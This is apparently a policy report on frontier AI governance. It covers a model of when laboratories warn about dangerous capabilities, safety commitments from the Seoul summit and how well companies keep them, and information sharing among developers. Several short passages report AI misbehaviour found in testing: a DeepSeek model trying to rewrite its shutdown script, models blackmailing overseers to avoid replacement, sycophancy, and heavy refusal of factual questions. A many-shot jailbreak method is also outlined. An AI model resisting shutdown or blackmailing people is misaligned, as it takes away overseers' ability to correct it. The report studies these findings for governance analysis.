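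B can learn something about A's progress because advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangerous capabilities. In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, compared with 10 per cent of those without one. Speeding up is worth nothing to B if A isn't advanced and 10 if it is, because B might otherwise lose a market it could still win. The drawbacks of speeding up count for 3, or 6 once B knows the danger is real. After a warning, B therefore gains from speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is above 60 per cent. If B has no news, it keeps to its plan.

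A's decision depends on four quantities:

- b is A's return from reporting, which includes the value to A of the precautions and any outside reward.
- k is the cost of preparing the report, which in the example can be anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely.
- x is the chance that B speeds up after a warning.
- K is what A loses if B speeds up, which is 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it isn't.

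A publishes the warning if the cost of doing so, k, is less than b − K × x. An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose, so it will accept less cost to publish a warning. When b is 4 and x is 0.61, for example, an advanced laboratory publishes if k is below 2.18, while a less advanced one publishes if k is below 3.39. If k is 3, only the less advanced laboratory publishes, although both have the same evidence.

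B takes this silence into account. If B sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would report that only 44 per cent of warnings would come from them, and B would lose by speeding up. If B never sped up, 70 per cent would come from them, and B would gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and B has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. When b is 4, B speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

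### Why paying for warnings can backfire

Suppose a government wants more warnings and raises the return from 4 to 5. If B behaved as before, the share of advanced laboratories reporting a finding would rise from 18 to 27 per cent, and the share of others from 28 to 37 per cent. The increase is proportionally larger for the advanced laboratories, so they would account for 63 per cent of warnings. B would then speed up more often, and some advanced laboratories would stop reporting until they accounted for 60 per cent of warnings again. In the end, 23 per cent of advanced laboratories and 35 per cent of others would report, and B would speed up after 76 per cent of warnings.

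The government could easily miss the damage, because it would see more warnings, all of them true, from the same mix of laboratories as before. It would notice the extra racing only if it looked at what rivals did afterwards.

In the example, the precautions that follow a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit raises it by 4. The table compares three cases. The last one adds a confidential channel that lets A warn some defenders without B finding out.

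| | Return of 4, public warnings only | Return of 7, public warnings only | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a finding publicly | 18% | 33% | 21% |
| Advanced laboratories that report it confidentially | – | – | 10% |
| Other laboratories that report it (all publicly) | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
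| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

At a return of 4, pursuit adds an average of about 2.4 points of risk per warning, slightly less than the precautions remove. The overall change is tiny because only about 4 per cent of all projects lead to a warning. At a return of 7, B always speeds up, and each warning makes an accident 1 point more likely. The precautions and the pursuit cancel out at a return of just under 5, and risk is lowest at a return of about 2.5. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so a government can't use them to decide how much to pay.

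In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if A gets no outside reward for them. An accident would hurt A too, so A will accept the burden of reporting and the loss from pursuit only if the precautions do more good than the pursuit does harm. Warnings may not reduce the risk if A also gains something else from speaking, such as publicity or a subsidy. A modest reward can still help, because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so may warn too rarely.

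In a podcast on 21 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese technology account, Cyber Zen Heart, saw real concern about safety in the limited release, but also an attempt by Anthropic to show that it could charge more. If Anthropic did expect to gain customers or prestige, its willingness to warn is no longer proof that the warning made anyone safer. But expecting to gain wouldn't mean the warning failed to help, because the flaws were real and defenders fixed many of them.

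### Warning some defenders in private

Adding the confidential channel reduces pursuit after a public warning from 61 to 8 per cent, even though most warnings remain public. Ding assumes that a private report reaches fewer defenders and so lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. A private report earns the same outside reward, so its total return is 3.75, only 0.25 less than a public warning's.

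An advanced laboratory loses 3 if B speeds up, so the extra 0.25 from a public warning is worth the risk only if the chance of B speeding up is no more than about 8 per cent. If B sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that weren't advanced, and B would have no reason to react to them. The option of reporting privately is therefore enough to restrain B.

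Reporting also rises, from 18 to 31 per cent of advanced laboratories with a finding, counting both channels. With more warnings and much less pursuit, accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

The result depends heavily on the outside reward being about the same for public and private warnings. If only public warnings earned it, a private one would be worth just 0.5 in this example. Nobody would use the private channel, and B would go back to speeding up after 61 per cent of warnings. This could be a problem in practice, since a company gets publicity only for public warnings. A government that wanted private reports might have to offer a comparable reward, such as legal protection or faster approval of a release.

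### Where the Mythos case differs

In Ding's model, B has to infer A's progress, but OpenAI could read about Anthropic's because Anthropic published test scores and counts of working exploits along with the warning. Anthropic could have told defenders to prepare for a wave of attacks without saying how much better Mythos was than its previous model. Some of that detail was useful, because a bank is more likely to spend money on repairs if it understands how much has changed, but the bank doesn't need to know how many times the model broke into Firefox.

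The model also assumes that the confidential channel never leaks. Journalists learned of Anthropic's private warnings to officials within days of the draft leaking, and of Bessent's meeting with the banks within two or three days. Once a rival expects private warnings to become public, an advanced laboratory has less reason to use them.

Some of Anthropic's rivals were also among the defenders. Google develops frontier models and was a Glasswing partner, so it could try Mythos on its own software and see what the model could do. Anthropic could hardly have left Google out, given how many people depend on Google's products. But including Google gave one of Anthropic's strongest competitors more information about the model's capabilities than the public received.

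Having several rivals could also change the result. Ding considers only one, but OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers all learned of the warning at about the same time. Each might speed up because it expected the others to, even if Anthropic's lead alone wouldn't have worried it. Ding accepts that news of progress would discourage a developer that believed it could never catch up, but Anthropic's rivals probably didn't believe that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Chinese developers could match Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SecurityWeek.

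The model does not include governments, which can punish a developer for what it reveals. A company that saw the Commerce Department suspend access to two of Anthropic's models in June may worry that reporting a dangerous capability will lead to the same treatment. That worry would be another reason to stay silent, and it would be strongest for companies with the most capable models.

A foreign government may also react to a warning in ways a company would not. Beijing seems to have worried more about an attack than about losing a market. Telling it about a dangerous model through the US–China incident channel would keep the news from the public but give it to the government most likely to feel threatened. This is very different from Ding's confidential channel, in which the rival hears nothing.

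### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for software flaws. They tell the software's maintainers first and usually publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Anthropic followed a similar timetable for the flaws that Mythos found. But the model itself was also a hazard, and no patch could remove its abilities. Defenders needed to know what kind of attacks were coming and roughly how long they had to prepare.

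In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed extending the practice to dangerous capabilities. Under their plan, a coordinator would collect evidence from developers and outside researchers. It would pass important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond, ideally before other developers had models with the same abilities. Some reports would be voluntary, and the law could require others.

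Parts of this system now exist, mostly inside the companies. Glasswing gave chosen defenders a head start. In October, Anthropic replaced it with a wider programme, which has three levels of access and is open to applications from security professionals. OpenAI runs its own version. The American and British testing institutes also see some models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI reported December's cryptographic weaknesses to the US government before telling the public.

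There is still no central coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic said in April that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to do this work. Six months later, Anthropic itself still decided who could use its models. OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers to give access to anyone who passes clear and largely automatic checks.

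A small group is easier to keep quiet, but it leaves out thousands of organisations that run the same vulnerable software. A large programme protects more of them, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker gains access or that a rival learns what the model can do. A coordinator could handle the two problems separately by warning many organisations but giving only a few access to the models.

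Officials also seem to be improvising in passing warnings on. Bessent and Powell could gather the bank chiefs quickly partly because many of the chiefs were already in Washington for another meeting. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, says the two officials briefed the heads of five banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, and argues for a set procedure for such meetings. Smaller banks use much of the same software and would presumably want the same warning.

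Another gap is the findings that laboratories never report. Ding suggests requiring developers to give records of every relevant test to an oversight body or independent evaluator, which would keep them confidential. It could compare these records with the published warnings to see who had stayed silent. Confidentiality matters even more when reporting is compulsory. In the numerical example, a rival that could read every finding would know that 70 per cent came from advanced laboratories, and would speed up every time.

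A coordinator inside the US government would do little for the Chinese hospitals and banks that Glasswing left out, unless it also sent Chinese network defenders each fix as soon as it was ready. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known flaws into working attacks, so organisations that install fixes late are especially at risk.

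## Company safety commitments from the Seoul summit

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set limits in advance on the risks they would accept and to hold back any model that exceeded those limits. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no outside body had told it to.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

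Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the declaration. Britain and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did sign the Paris one. China also did not join a second Seoul statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union said they would develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

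In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with its own thresholds for when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach later, but they had to explain their reasons publicly.

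The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments". OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that could help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing the model. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and the Seoul text contains no penalty for getting this wrong.

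According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the drafters of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the promises would be of limited use without Chinese participation. Only one of them, Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.ai), signed in time. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) reported the growing Chinese presence three days before the Paris summit opened.

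### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed, under their legal names.

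AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Seoul commitments and the Chinese companies' promises as closely alike. That is fair for much of AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), in which the Chinese companies also promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and be open about their limitations. They went further than the Seoul text on protecting training data from tampering, and promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They also agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but did not promise to stop if a model fell short of one, or say what else they would do.

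Some signatories, including DeepSeek, published accounts in July 2025 of how they had carried out the commitments. CAICT, which also tests Chinese models, released ratings that month for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has withheld names from most of its other results, which makes it hard for outsiders to press a particular company to improve.

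### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. This is the latest full count, from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated December).

| Home country | Signed | Published | Had not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
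| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records steps by two of the eight missing companies. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a partial update, covering nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Two Seoul signatories, Zhipu and Mistral, still had no full public framework. Neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, Chinese companies that had not signed. DeepSeek then released a summary of its first risk policy on 3 December, so it had done more to meet the Seoul commitments than Zhipu had by the summer.

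Some companies published frameworks that left out parts of what they had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies included all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere included none.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow what they have written, and their own reports are evidently a poor guide. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), Anthropic and xAI reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI was still working on it. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. Seven months later, its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

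Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based in the United States, China and France respectively. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a D−, which the institute attributed largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), noted that binding rules on incident reporting and content labels gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some points. The index reflects the institute's own point of view in places. For instance, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

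### How companies score against their promises

Researchers have checked an older set of promises more closely. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

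The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

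All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues could credit only seven with belonging to one that actually shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for giving the government nonpublic information.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would get zero. Some high scores also mean less than they appear to. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those with no image or audio models passed automatically.

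*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised far more using only existing provisions.

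The frameworks were relatively strong on who decides about a release, with ten of the 12 scoring at least half marks. They were much weaker on the basis for that decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul text had said it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody had yet identified. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

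The standard was demanding, and staff at SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write it. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, whether or not the scoring is fair, leaving a word like "severe" undefined allows a company to decide what it meant after the tests.

### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have also made their limits depend on what competitors do. The dates of the American versions below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

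| Company | Version | How a rival can change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | If rivals lack equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Meta | July 2025 | The top threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat |
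| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The company may take account of "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | The amount of review depends on how a model compares with the best models from other developers |

Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger if a careless rival had already created it. OpenAI attached the conditions that it would announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Unlike the other two, Meta's clause requires no decision to relax anything. Once another company's model can do the same harm, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables it, so the threshold doesn't apply.

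DeepSeek places each unreleased model in one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), a model in the lowest tier is weaker in that area than the strongest available open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats that open-weight model needs extra analysis and an ethics committee's approval. If it also matches the frontier, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its red lines, or keep the weights private.

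The red lines are fixed, but how closely a model is scrutinized depends on how it compares with competitors' models. Suppose Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model at hacking. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would avoid committee review for hacking, even if it were much more dangerous than anything DeepSeek had released before. If Moonshot then released a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model could improve by the same amount and still avoid review.

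Stelling and colleagues warn that under relative standards, a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the rest. A single careless developer might be enough to start such a decline. Open-weight models make it more likely, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters that protect an online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without such filters and 12 per cent with them. DeepSeek will now test its open-weight candidates without filters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

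Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses depend on a rival's safeguards as well as its capabilities, so a developer that could confirm those safeguards were in place would have less reason to relax its own.

### Other changes, and the companies' defence

Some revisions had nothing to do with rivals. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company replaced those years and the example with "historical rates", which makes the threshold much harder to check. Its revised framework also covered new dangers, including manipulation by AI, so it was stronger in some respects. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for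 the weaker wording at either company. If the companies gave none, they broke their Seoul promise to explain such changes.

Anthropic made the largest change. It published its first policy in September 2023. In version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, some citing competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

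Anthropic explained its policy change at length, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in an updated version of their paper. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of these companies, has likewise argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage developers against rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's new policy also provides for outside audits, which could make its remaining promises easier to check.

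A company that is more careful than its rivals can reasonably cite that as a reason to continue development, but any of them can make the same argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each continue because the other two are less careful, at least two of them are mistaken. A company that stopped alone would also be more convincing to other developers and the Chinese government than one that promised to stop only if everyone else did.

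Anthropic and OpenAI both said in mid-2026 that they supported having the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they wanted developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, none offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

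### Whether a threshold stopped a model

Until the summer of 2026, no company had publicly reported cancelling a model because it crossed a threshold in its framework, but thresholds did lead to extra precautions. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. The safeguards took work and made the model refuse some harmless questions.

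The limited release of Mythos Preview comes closer to a stop, but Anthropic did not attribute it to a threshold it had set beforehand. Two other Anthropic models were suspended in June by government order. OpenAI's statement in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards may be a better example. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) mentions that statement alongside Anthropic's delay.

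A developer can hold something back without a published framework. AI Safety in China noted in September that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax kept some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model in December. Neither company had a framework in the most recent count that covered it.

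### Summits, laws and reputations

The Seoul summit probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first ones in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so the summit did not cause those.

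The frameworks also came to look alike. All 12 in METR's 2025 count described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and 11 covered the security of model weights. Later companies could draw on three published examples, the Seoul text, and the work of METR, which introduced the idea in 2023 and offers sample drafts. DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is good evidence that methods spread once they are published. Clauses about rivals may have spread in the same way, since a company that reads a competitor's framework can also copy its exceptions.

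Since 2025, laws have probably mattered more than the summit. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. These laws build on the voluntary format, so the largest effect of the Seoul commitments may have been to give legislators a format they could make compulsory.

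The Californian law also has the side effect of giving a company's lawyers good reason to prefer "may" to "will" in its framework, because the company can be fined for violating what it wrote. Under the European code, a company can comply without publishing its full framework, so rivals can't learn from it.

Reputation is the hardest influence to measure. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may have encouraged these six to keep their promises, but they are also some of the largest and most closely watched developers. Bad publicity did not improve xAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute, which fell from D to F between two editions of the assessment. DeepSeek received an F in July 2026, partly for having no framework, and published its policy five months later. The criticism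 may have helped, but by then DeepSeek was also releasing models close to the frontier, and other developers had begun to announce their own limits.

Governments are still collecting voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits partly address a complaint by Wang and colleagues, who had found that nobody was responsible for checking the 2023 commitments. But all six signatories are American, and unless they publish the results, the audits will not help a Chinese developer judge whether its rivals are keeping their word.

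## Information sharing among companies in AI, nuclear power and chemicals

American AI companies also share information directly, mostly about attacks on their models and ways to stop them. US nuclear operators and chemical makers began similar cooperation decades ago, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal, so there has been time to see the results. Nuclear plants became much safer, but chemical companies that joined their industry's programme cut pollution more slowly than companies that stayed out.

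### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications* page lists no new members since then. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement the six members signed in March 2025 on what they would tell each other. It covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. It also covers attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or hacking without human direction. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a dangerous capability does not have to tell the others.

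The Forum had already tried early briefings, notifying researchers at other companies when Anthropic was publishing ways to jailbreak models and when OpenAI was publishing reports on misuse. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. One that Anthropic described in April 2024 fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI answers harmful questions, until the real model does the same. Anthropic told other developers about it in confidence before publishing, which gave them time to adjust their models.

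The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared all the kinds of information in the agreement, but its examples were vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no example of a company telling its competitors about a dangerous capability, which would be the most sensitive thing to share. It also did not say how often members share information, or name a release that anyone had changed as a result. Members probably fix weaknesses they hear about, since each fix protects their own product.

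Chinese developers could probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical standard. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released about three months after a comparable Anthropic model, would very likely qualify. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum also requires applicants to have a record of work on safety, and DeepSeek published its first risk policy only in December 2026.

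The legal obstacles look harder to overcome. In June 2026 the Forum's director told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could share under export control and competition law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). US export rules generally don't apply to published information, so anyone in China can read the Forum's public papers on testing. That exemption doesn't cover a private message to a Chinese developer about a flaw in an American model. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but did not say whether these included Chinese ones.

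### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety, and both published their findings in August. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks better. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. The OpenAI models answered many more but also got more wrong.

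Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 was somewhat too ready to agree with users. In invented scenarios, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people in charge of them to avoid being replaced.

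A rival has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, and it may use tests the developer hasn't thought of. But these models were already on sale, so the findings could not delay their release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results were published. Neither company said it had withdrawn or postponed a model because of the findings.

The two companies cooperated on safety during a dispute over access. Shortly before they published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests. A company can therefore let a competitor test a model without trusting that competitor in much else, at least when the model is already public. Testing an unreleased model would require more trust, because the competitor would learn about the model before its release.

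### Alerts about copying

Copying a model by distillation takes a huge number of queries, which the copier can spread across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each American company can see only the accounts on its own service. If one company tells the others which network addresses or payment details its suspicious accounts have in common, they can look for the same pattern.

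OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun exchanging this kind of information through the Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole argued to Congress that stopping such copying matters for safety, because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes the weights, criminals can use those abilities too.

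That concern is fair, but the companies would want to stop the copying anyway, because it helps competitors build similar products cheaply. Sharing the alerts involves no self-restraint. American developers are also using their main private channel partly to keep information from Chinese developers. A Chinese company would probably hesitate to report its own accidents there, even if the Forum invited it to.

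### The planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release.

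*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch the body, whose name is still tentative, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. If the auditors saw unreleased models, the body could influence releases much more than the Forum does. But nobody has said what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

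Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private body, but most firms that deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without federal oversight. A developer could leave the AI body and carry on as before, unlike a broker leaving FINRA, which would usually have to stop doing business with the public.

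The industry is also divided. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta belongs to the Forum, advised President Trump against the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez says he accepts the need for rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. The body could partly address his objection by giving smaller developers and outsiders votes, but it would still have difficulty getting Meta to follow its rules if Meta refused to join.

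### What competition law allows

American competition law treats sharing a warning very differently from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because such information is very different from prices or business plans. A report of a jailbreak is similar to this threat information. An agreement among competitors to delay new models would limit what customers could buy, which is much closer to what the law is meant to prevent.

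Arguing that the delay is for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this as a reason for suppressing competition.

Each developer remains free to slow down by itself, and companies that independently make the same choice have not broken the law. Whether the companies acted independently will probably matter in a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported the suit in September, after the leaders of all four companies had spoken in favour of a slower pace that month. Their shared public support for slowing down is weak evidence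 that they agreed to do it, but the suit could still make companies more cautious about discussing their plans.

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies sharing information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

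Companies may not need a new law for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing routes offer some antitrust protection. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a joint plan before carrying it out. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims.

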